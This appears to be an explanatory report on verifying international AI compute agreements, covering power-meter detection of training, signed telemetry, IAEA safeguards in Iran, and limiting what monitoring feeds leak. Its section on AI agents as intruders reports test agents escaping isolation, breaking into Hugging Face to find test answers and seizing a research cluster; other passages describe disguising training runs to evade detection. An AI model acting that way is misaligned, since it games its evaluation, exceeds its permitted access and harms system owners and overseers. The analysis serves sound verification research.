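Probes on individual GPUs would be impractical at most large sites, so the meter on the building's power supply is more promising. Chips that train one model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference responds to requests that arrive at irregular times, so its power draw has no steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a sonar method that tracks a rhythm as it slowly speeds up or slows down.

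In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a main training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility's 15-minute totals would average out the rhythm.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit for a full day of observation, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but monitoring over a full day still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

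These figures depend on a model of how data centers use power, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site. Equipment that switches on and off about once a second could cause false alarms. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm from the readings, and some operators already smooth their power draw to protect the grid. The method also misses training in which the chips do not work in step.

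Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The papers from that autumn give some rates, but these come from a single GPU or from simulations.

### A shared record of telemetry

An open observatory for GPU telemetry, proposed in 2026, would fill part of this gap. Publicly funded computing clusters would publish their counter readings, labeled with what the machines were doing at the time. Researchers could use the data to build classifiers, attack them and agree on measurement standards. The first goal would be to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. External power probes, network monitoring and cryptographic checks could follow.

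The proposal begins with counters because the chips already have them and reading them adds almost no overhead. It suggests starting in Switzerland, where the Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 processors. Researchers used Alps to train Apertus, a language model with public training data. Commercial laboratories have machines this large but probably wouldn't publish the labels.

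The observatory is modeled on a volunteer project from 2019. When Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, failed for about a week that July, outsiders had no independent way to see what was wrong. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that tracked the satellites in public. GPU telemetry is harder to collect because it stays inside the data center unless the operator releases it, whereas satellites broadcast to everyone. An operator might also try to deceive the observatory, a problem the Galileo volunteers did not face.

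The main objection is that an owner with something to hide controls the software that reports the counters. This matters less when a cloud company checks its customers, because a customer who rents a GPU usually can't alter the underlying machine. It matters most under a treaty, where the data center's owner or its government is the party under suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari accept the objection and make their results conditional on hardware that protects and signs the readings.

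Ansari adds that chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, not as evidence, and considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. New metering circuits could be more trustworthy, but the survey cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

By the proposal's own account, the volunteers would be the operators nobody worries about, and a laboratory could cite its participation as a reason to refuse real inspections. The laboratory's data would still be useful for measuring error rates, since the existing experiments lack labelled recordings from thousands of chips. However, a research cluster may run little commercial inference, which is the work a classifier would most often have to distinguish from training.

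## How can an inspectorate trust an instrument on a rival's soil?

An inspectorate that does not trust the operator's software can clamp its own meter onto the power cable. But the meter sits in a building that the host controls, and its readings leave over the host's network, so the host could alter them. The host, in turn, may worry that a sealed box built by foreigners will send out more data than the two sides agreed.

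Both suspicions are as old as nuclear arms control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 1985 that the United States had seen a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviet Union had seen checks on military activities before any disarmament as espionage.

Verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests raised this problem, because small explosions are best detected from inside the country that sets them off. One side would have to leave unmanned seismic stations on the other's territory for years. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working out how both sides could trust the data.

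### Signing without hiding

Encryption protects only the inspectorate. The host would have to let data leave the country without being able to read it, and could never be sure that it contained only ground movements. The alternative is to authenticate the readings without encrypting them. Each reading is sent in plain text with a code that lets the inspectorate check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it.

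The simplest way for an inspectorate to trust the instrument today is with digital signatures like those on the IAEA's declarations portal. A sealed module inside the instrument signs with a private key that never leaves it, and everyone, including the host, can check the signatures with the public key. The module stamps each reading with the time and a serial number, signs the result and passes it to the host. The host reads it, confirms it contains only the agreed items and forwards it to the inspectorate, which checks the signature.

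Suppose a meter at a data center records 80 MW at 14:00 and signs the result as reading number 51,204. If the host changes the figure to 60 MW, the signature no longer matches. If it sends yesterday's reading again, the time and serial number are wrong. If it deletes the reading, the inspectorate receives number 51,203 and then number 51,205. Because the host can't tamper with the data unnoticed, the inspectorate doesn't need a private line out of the country, and the host can inspect everything before it leaves.

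The signature itself could still hide a message. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and whoever programmed the module could choose those numbers to encode a few extra bits. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, described such "subliminal channels" in the 1980s. A host can close this channel by insisting on a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

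### Who holds which key

When an instrument signs its readings with a single private key, nobody can settle a dispute over whether a reading is genuine. If the inspectorate supplied the module that holds the key, it may have kept a copy. It could then forge a reading that showed a violation, so a guilty host could dismiss a genuine reading as a forgery. If the host supplied the module, it could forge readings that showed no violation.

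Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved the problem of trusting an instrument on a rival's soil by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. With digital signatures, the host and the inspectorate would each install a module, and a reading would count only if it carried both signatures. The table shows the worst case, in which each side has secretly kept a copy of its own module's private key.

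| | Host | Inspectorate | Other treaty parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in plain text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private key of the host's module | Yes | No | No |
| Private key of the inspectorate's module | No | Yes | No |
| Both public keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither the host nor the inspectorate can produce both signatures alone. If the host published its own private key to discredit the record, the inspectorate could still trust the data because its own signature would still be good. Other states might fear that the two had colluded, or that one had stolen the other's key. They could add a module of their own, because in Simmons's scheme an undetected forgery requires all the contributors to act together. Simmons concluded that arbiters could also be persuaded that the data were authentic.

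The scheme does not let the host check whether the box contains a hidden microphone or radio. If the inspectorate delivered ten supposedly identical meters, though, the host could pick nine at random to take apart and install the tenth. If one contained something extra, the host would find it nine times out of ten.

Simmons also assumed that a suitable measuring system already existed and that a host could cheat only by manipulating its data. This is reasonable for a seismometer, because a host can hardly stop the ground from shaking, but less reasonable for a data center's power meter, because an electrician can run a second cable around it.

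### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, applied data authentication on a global scale. Its protocol lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 record seismic waves, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty still lacks several of the ratifications it needs to enter into force, but most of the stations already operate.

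The stations sign their data and send them to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Fifty primary seismic stations transmit continuously, and their readings arrive within minutes. The other 120 send data on request. Radioactivity results take about three days, because a station has to collect dust on a filter, let natural radioactivity fade and measure what remains.

Every state that has signed the test-ban treaty is entitled to the raw data as well as the centre's analysis. A government that accuses another of testing can therefore point to readings that the accused also has, and a government that distrusts the centre can repeat its calculations. States can share this data because ground tremors reveal little that they want to keep secret. A data center's power records could reveal much more, so a compute inspectorate probably could not share its data as openly as the test-ban network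 does.

The network also has redundancy that a compute feed would lack. Stations in many countries can detect a large explosion, so losing one station weakens detection without ending it. If the meter on a data center's cable stops reporting, no meter in a neighbouring country can record the same current.

### Cameras, seals and shared equipment

The IAEA's problem is closer to the compute one, because each of its instruments watches a particular room, tank or container. According to the IAEA's August 2025 report, its register of safeguards equipment listed about 55,600 items at the end of June 2025. They had cost more than €259 million and supported its work in 59 states.

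Many of these instruments maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspectorate trust an earlier count without repeating it. An inspector can count the fuel in a storage cask and seal the lid, and if the seal is intact six months later, nobody has to open the cask. Inspectors used to send the older metal seals back to headquarters for checking, but they can verify a newer type on the spot. The IAEA has also begun to replace its electronic seals with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it has deployed at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" refers to the use of paired public and private keys. For larger stores, a laser curtain can detect anyone entering an area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

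An inspectorate could use the same methods on spare accelerators, which power meters do not detect. An inspector could count the spares in a storeroom once and then seal the door.

National authorities provide some of the cameras and associated hardware for joint use with the IAEA, and they help develop the software that reviews the recordings. Sharing equipment saves money and reassures the host that it knows what the camera can do. But because the host has handled the equipment, the inspectorate needs its own assurance that the pictures are genuine.

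With remote data transmission, unattended cameras and sensors send their data to the IAEA in Vienna or to a regional office, so inspectors no longer have to travel to collect it. The IAEA can also notice earlier when an instrument is deteriorating. In the year to June 2025, it approved the routine use of remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In Ukraine, unattended equipment helped it track nuclear material at sites that the war made hard for inspectors to reach.

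The IAEA reported that its cameras, radiation detectors, unattended monitors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in that year. It defined availability as:

1 − (system failures ÷ total number of system uses)

Fewer than one use in a thousand therefore ended in a failure, and the IAEA attributes this low rate to redundant equipment and preventive maintenance. The rate counts uses rather than hours, so it doesn't show what share of the year a camera was recording. It also doesn't measure access, because a camera that a host has removed is no longer in use and can't add to the failures.

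The IAEA is developing the Near Real Time System with the European Commission to speed up the analysis of instrument data at Onkalo, a Finnish repository where operators will bury spent reactor fuel about 450 metres underground. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues, 2024) describes software that would combine readings from instruments along the fuel's route and compare them with the operator's declared activities. It would then notify the IAEA, Euratom, the Finnish authority and the operator that the data match, and inspectors would be needed only at key decision points.

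Speed matters at Onkalo because an inspector can hardly check the fuel once the operator has welded it into a copper canister and placed it in the bedrock. By August 2025 the IAEA had a first prototype of the Finnish system and had begun developing a similar one for two facilities in Japan. A compute inspectorate could compare power readings with declared deliveries in much the same way, but like the Finnish system, it would need a declaration to check against.

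### Iran, from sealed recordings to no access

Finland wants its repository to pass inspection, but Iran gradually withdrew from monitoring that it had accepted in 2015 under a deal with six world powers, which limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal added instruments beyond those that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts and a device at the Natanz plant that measured uranium enrichment as it took place. According to the advocacy think tank FDD (2022), that device could send its results to Vienna within hours.

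The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the extra measures on the 23rd. On 21 February the two sides reached a compromise, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes as a temporary technical understanding of up to three months. The instruments would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings. According to the state broadcaster Press TV (2021), Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if sanctions were fully lifted within three months and would otherwise erase them.

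The two sides extended the arrangement in May by one month, according to the IAEA (2021), and it continued after that. A September 2021 report in the same IAEA series describes a new agreement that let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both parties' seals. The seals worked like Simmons's two signatures, since neither side could open the recordings without the other finding out. The IAEA could not watch the recordings in the meantime, but it hoped to use them to recover its continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

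Some of those recordings never became available. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged IAEA equipment and destroyed data, and Iran did not allow replacement cameras there until December. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) concluded that a full record of two types of centrifuge part was no longer possible.

On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that it would remove the enrichment monitor, a flow meter at a heavy water plant and the 27 cameras installed under the deal. Inspectors took down the first ones the next day and stored them, with their data, under IAEA seal. About 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

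The IAEA estimated that it could still check Iran's declarations against the stored data if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter measures. A compute agreement would need a similar limit on interruptions, since a fast-growing stock of accelerators changes noticeably within a month.

The gap in Iran lasted far longer. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency had lacked access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

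Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in late August, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. According to a March 2026 statement by the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, Iran still admitted inspectors to sites that the June attacks had not affected, but not to the others.

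On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all field verification there. Inspectors visited Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. They carried out no inspections in the following reporting period, according to the EU's September statement to the IAEA board. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that they had inspected only Bushehr in the most recent quarter.

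The most serious loss concerns uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attacks began, and had verified 432.9 kg. It does not know where the material is now. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

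The parties disagree about who caused the interruption. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but holds that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

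Both accounts are partly true. The bombing ended inspections in June 2025, but Iran had already withheld recordings and removed cameras, and it later refused access to the bombed sites. A compute agreement could lose a feed in either way, since a signature does not stop a host from disconnecting it or an enemy from destroying the building.

### Outside the signed record

A compute inspectorate could use signatures to establish that a power reading came from a particular meter and that nobody had changed it since, but only while the private keys stayed secret. MIRI's warning about attackers extracting keys from chips also applies to meters. Designers can make a module erase its key when somebody opens it, and inspectors can visit to examine the casing and test the meter with a known load.

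Such visits would also help inspectors check that the instruments cover the whole site. A genuine meter can send a validly signed reading of 80 MW while another 40 MW enters the building through a cable it does not measure. A camera can record one door while workers carry chips out of another. Inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans, trace the cables and look for generators, then return after any construction work. The IAEA does similar work at nuclear plants, checking them against the design information the state has provided.

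An inspectorate has to know where a building is before it can trust an instrument inside it. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report, seen by Reuters, in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

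## What could leak from a live compute feed, and who could use it?

A live compute feed would give one inspectorate the addresses, chip counts and power readings of data centers in many countries. Governments would have to consider who else might get this information, since rival governments, competing companies and attackers would want different parts of it. Intruders have already targeted both the IAEA and the OPCW, and Iran accuses the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Israel, which the agency denies.

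### Capacity, schedules and addresses

A rival state would want to know how much compute a country has and when the amount changes. It might learn from an annual return that the country held 1 million H100 equivalents in December. A live feed could show another 100,000 arriving in March and going into use in May. The rival could then judge whether its export controls were working and how long its lead would last.

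Under some agreements, such figures would be shared deliberately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists declarations, monitoring data and inspection results among the information that would support independent verification by the United States and China. Staff who leaked the data would face criminal penalties, but a government that received them lawfully could still quietly pass them to its own companies.

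Those companies would care most about a competitor's training schedule, and power readings reveal a lot about it. Kimpson and colleagues explain that training makes a building's power draw rise and fall in a steady rhythm, at a pace that depends on the size of the AI model, the amount of data in each step and the hardware. In their model of a data center, the dips in power are deeper and less frequent during fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained AI model to particular uses, than during the main training run.

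Suppose a site's computing equipment draws about 80 MW in a steady rhythm from 3 March to 10 May, then switches to a slower rhythm with deeper dips. A competitor could infer that a 68-day training run had ended and that the developer was preparing the model for release. At 1.4 kW per accelerator, the run used roughly 93 million accelerator-hours, from which the competitor could estimate its cost. The inference could be wrong, because the two rhythms overlap in range and the model of these rhythms rests on simulated data. A competitor could still use it, because acting on a good guess requires less certainty than an inspectorate needs to accuse a state.

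An inspectorate's files could contain both the location of the building to target in a missile strike and the details of equipment and software needed to break into the site over the internet.

### Why a live feed is worth more to a spy

A thief who copies an annual return at the end of June gets figures that are six months old. If the country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, those figures miss 37% of the current total, and the thief has to break in again to update them. A thief with hidden access to a live feed keeps receiving new data until someone discovers the access. At two readings a second, the slowest rate that suits Kimpson and colleagues' method, each site would supply about 63 million readings a year.

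The sequence of readings also reveals what no single reading can, such as when a training run began, how often it stopped and how long the site took to recover. In a war, an attacker could watch the power reading to see whether a strike had worked.

A spy who wanted data on compute in ten countries would normally have to break into ten governments or dozens of companies. If they all report to one inspectorate, one break-in might be enough.

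Encryption can protect the readings in transit. In Simmons's scheme they are in plain text so that the host can check them, but the host could check each one and then encrypt it before sending it over the internet. A spy would then concentrate on the computers at either end.

### Break-ins and attempted break-ins

The OPCW case is the best documented. On 10 April 2018 four Russians flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later they parked a rented car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with its boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for breaking into wifi networks and intercepting users' log-in data, and an antenna lay under a jacket. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, Dutch intelligence officers intervened while the equipment was running and escorted the men out of the country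 before anyone had hacked the OPCW's systems.

The Dutch identified the four as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Their evidence included the equipment, photographs from one man's camera and a taxi receipt for a trip from a street behind a GRU barracks to the airport. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies". The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more cyber activity since the start of 2018.

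The officers' targeting of log-in data matters for any portal, because a thief who can log in as a staff member may be able to read whatever that person can open, even if every file arrived encrypted. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, and a laptop contained searches for a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. A spy might likewise try to reach a compute inspectorate through the companies that make its meters or the laboratories that test them.

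The IAEA lost data in 2012 through neglect. A group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the agency and demanded that they call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. In DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012), an IAEA spokesperson said the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time before. According to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), nobody had wiped it. Parastoo later claimed to have confidential information and access to a newer server. In The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, the non-proliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis suggested that the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, not inspections.

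An inspected state may also spy on its inspectors. In June 2025 Grossi said that the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The agency made its case in a confidential report, so the public must rely mainly on the agency's own account. A state that reads such files can learn which of its statements inspectors doubt and prepare answers. Under a compute agreement, it could move chips out of a building before inspectors asked to see the site.

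### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without a person directing them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards when they escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used log-in credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They also shared their discoveries and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

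OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed this kind of access that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not see its significance. The alert that exposed the whole operation came on 19 July, 54 days after the first escape. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

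These agents were cheating on a test, not spying on an inspectorate. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, so a hostile government could direct similar agents at a portal. SIX dates from 2014 and the State Declarations Portal from 2017. Personal log-ins make it harder to impersonate an official, but they don't protect against an unknown flaw in the server.

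A compute portal would therefore need to keep its contents encrypted on every public-facing machine and give each account as little access as possible. Staff would have to watch for unusual activity at all hours and have the authority to shut the system down. They should also delete old data or move it offline, which would have prevented the 2012 theft.

### What Iran accuses the IAEA of

Iran accuses the IAEA itself of passing information to Iran's enemies. In November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the first nuclear site Israel attacked that June was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. He said the IAEA had helped equip a test room at the plant, and that the strike hit exactly that room. *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him as saying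 that only the IAEA knew of the plant, but it quotes him as saying only that information about the plant was "available to the IAEA", which is a much weaker claim.

The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Grossi called the accusations lies and said the attacked sites were publicly well known. The precision of a strike cannot show where the attacker got its information, and Israel had other sources. In 2018 its intelligence service, Mossad, raided Iran's nuclear archive and later gave the IAEA much of what it took.

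Other allegations have less evidence behind them. In June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars cited unnamed sources who said that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA had reached Israeli intelligence, according to Iran Front Page's *Informed Sources*. It also mentioned earlier reports that scientists' names had leaked through the IAEA before several of them were assassinated. An Iranian outlet then published documents as proof, including an Israeli request to meet Grossi and an email about a panel discussion. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, first published in an Israeli newspaper, says they appear to contain no concrete evidence.

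A narrower Iranian complaint is well founded, because confidential IAEA reports about Iran do reach journalists. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) and *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* both describe confidential reports that the agency had just sent to member states. Any government that receives a report could pass it on, so the source need not be an IAEA employee. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* that Iran has objected for more than two decades to the agency's handling of confidential information.

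Outsiders could also offer money for secrets to someone with access to a compute feed. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about a similar American offer, of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential.

Even an unproven accusation can damage an inspectorate. In September 2026, Iran still said that breaches of confidentiality had helped its enemies sabotage nuclear sites, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). A host could use such a claim to justify disconnecting a feed. A log of who had opened each file, which the host could audit, would give the inspectorate at least some way to respond.

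### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Hosts may also fear that a monitoring channel could send commands to their chips as well as collect data from them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. It told the company to explain the alleged risks and provide supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Associated Press, 2025).

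The regulator offered little public evidence and did not cite a test of an H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and to American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The lawmakers' proposal was a US bill from May 2025, according to heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. The bill was meant to stop smuggling, but it also made chips that Nvidia sold legally look suspicious.

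Later events partly support the claim about tracking. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which showed that it thinks it can locate chips with software that operators install. The announcement doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden tracker, let alone that anyone could switch the chip off from abroad.

A location check based on signal delay has to send a message to the chip, so the host must let outside messages reach it. A power meter clamped to a cable can send its readings out through a link that physically cannot carry messages in. The power meter would probably be much easier to accept for Chinese data centers full of American chips.

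### Data centers as targets in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS said that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Iran said it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and the data center consultancy Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

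Iran also threatened other data centers in the region. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, so an enemy may see a commercial cloud site as part of the war effort.

Iran hit AWS sites without a compute declaration, which suggests that hiding the addresses of large commercial sites would do little to protect them. AWS also announced the damage on its public status page. A site that only trains models has no such page and no bank customers whose outages would reveal a hit, so an attacker would learn more from its live power readings. Negotiators could put precise coordinates in a classified annex, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START I, and leave them out of the daily feed.

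### What outsiders can already see

Much of what a feed would carry is already public, at least roughly. Companies announce large data centers to investors, local authorities issue permits, and satellites photograph the buildings. Suppliers' records can also help reveal hidden sites, because a data center needs many specialised components besides chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

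Public sources reveal much less about what happens inside facilities. Satellite images showed activity at Iran's Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites, but the IAEA could not confirm its purpose without access. Grossi said the attacked sites were well known, but a known building can contain rooms that outsiders do not know about. The table compares what a rival can probably learn now with what a detailed feed would add.

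| Information | What outsiders can probably learn now | What a feed or registry would add | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large sites | Most of it | The exact hall that holds the accelerators | Attackers |
| Location of small or hidden sites | Little | The address | Attackers and rival states |
| Maximum power | An estimate from cooling equipment and permits | A more precise figure | Nobody very much |
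| Number and type of accelerators | Estimates from sales and company statements | Exact counts for each hall | Rival states |
| Date when new chips start work | Within months, from construction and announcements | Within days | Rival states and competitors |
| Power draw from second to second | Almost nothing | Training schedules, breakdowns and recovery times | Competitors and attackers |

The most sensitive new information would be exact chip types, dates and high-frequency power readings. The addresses of large commercial sites would reveal little new. Epoch AI's public survey covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, which gives a rough idea of how much is still hard to observe from public sources.

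A feed would also reveal more about some sites than others. A listed American company has already told its investors a good deal, while a government that builds on military land may have told nobody. Satellites would struggle to find underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections and compute tracking there could expose unrelated secrets. Without that separation, governments would have the strongest reasons to keep a feed out of the sites their rivals know least about.

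## How little data could a compute feed carry and still be useful?

An inspectorate can answer many of its questions without the detailed power readings that competitors and attackers would want. If an agreement caps a country's accelerators, for example, the inspectorate needs to know each month whether the total is above the cap, but not the total itself or the dates of training runs. A feed that reported just this could carry very little data, but it would catch only breaches of the cap.

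Harack, Trager and colleagues call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state must be open to show that it is complying, but that openness may also make it less secure.

### From 87.6 million numbers to 12 bits

If a country's data centers have 10,000 meters that each report hourly, they produce 87.6 million numbers a year, or about 350 megabytes. A threshold flag, which reports only whether a quantity has passed an agreed limit, is one bit, so sending it monthly takes 12 bits a year. The full readings would be easy to send, so the reason to cut them is to limit what they reveal.

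One intermediate option is for an operator to add up power readings over time and report only the total. A hall that used 57,600 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month averaged 80 MW, which is enough to show a large block of unlisted accelerators. But the total would be the same whether the hall drew a steady 80 MW or drew 100 MW for 24 days and nothing for six, so it doesn't show the pattern of power use during training. On A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity without changing the total energy.

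Reporting only totals across sites, as the OPCW's members do for chemicals, hides the figures for individual sites. The host can report a range, such as "between 100,000 and 200,000 accelerators", instead of an exact count of 140,000. It can delay sending the full readings by, say, 90 days, by which time a 68-day training run would be over. It can also keep the raw readings on site, send only a short fingerprint of them, and open the records when inspectors ask.

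| What the inspectorate receives | What it reveals | What it can still catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings from every site | Size, training schedule, breakdowns | Unlisted chips that are running, sudden growth, undeclared training | Chips that are switched off |
| Monthly total for each site | Average load and growth | Large unlisted additions | Training, short bursts of extra work |
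| Monthly total for all sites | The country's growth | A breach of a national power limit | Moves between sites |
| A band for each site | Rough size, and when it crosses an edge | Growth past an edge | Growth inside a band |
| One national threshold flag | Which side of the limit the country is on | A breach of that limit | Everything else |
| Raw readings, 90 days late | The same as raw readings, but old | The same violations, too late to stop many of them | Chips that are switched off |
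| Fingerprints of readings kept on site | Little beyond how often the site makes records | False entries in the records inspectors open, and any later change to them | False entries in the records they don't open |

None of these options covers a site without a meter.

### How totals and flags leak

A total can expose a single site to anyone who has a second, overlapping total. Suppose a state reports that its ten large sites drew 900 MW in March, and a separate report under an environmental agreement gives 820 MW for the nine commercial ones. Anyone with both reports can subtract and learn that the tenth, a military site, drew 80 MW, although neither report mentions it.

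Totals over time have the same weakness. If a site reports its use over the past twelve months and updates the figure every month, the change between two consecutive reports is the newest month's use minus that of the month that dropped out. Anyone who knows the monthly figures for the first year can work out the figure for every later month.

Owners can also subtract their own figures from a total, so if it covers only two companies, each can calculate the other's. Companies would care about this because, as Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emission Impossible*, a data center's energy use reflects its business volume and profitability. Negotiators could reduce the risk by fixing the groups of sites in advance, including several owners in each, and checking new reports against old ones for overlaps.

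Yes-or-no flags can reveal a country's approximate total if the inspectorate can keep choosing new thresholds. Suppose it knows only that a country has fewer than 1,024,000 accelerators, and the true number is 700,500. It asks whether the total exceeds 512,000 (yes), then 768,000 (no), 640,000 (yes) and 704,000 (no). Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers the inspectorate knows that the total lies between 700,000 and 701,000.

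A treaty could prevent this by fixing the threshold, but a change in the flag would still reveal the approximate total. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 8% a month, so in the month when the flag first reads "above", the total is probably within 8% of the threshold. Reporting the total in bands would reveal the same information each time it crossed an edge. If each band's upper edge were twice its lower one, a country growing at that rate would cross an edge about every nine months.

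### Fixing a figure now and revealing it later

A host may be willing to show inspectors a figure in June but not to send it abroad in January. The inspectorate wants to be sure that the figure it sees in June is the one the host recorded in January. A hash commitment satisfies both, because the host sends only the commitment in January and inspectors check the figure against it in June.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text, or find a different text with the same fingerprint. Suppose Hall 7 holds 20,000 accelerators on 31 December. The host writes down the hall, the date, the count and a long random number, and sends the inspectorate only the hash of that line. In June it hands over the line, and inspectors hash it and compare the two fingerprints. If the host has changed 20,000 to 25,000,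 they won't match.

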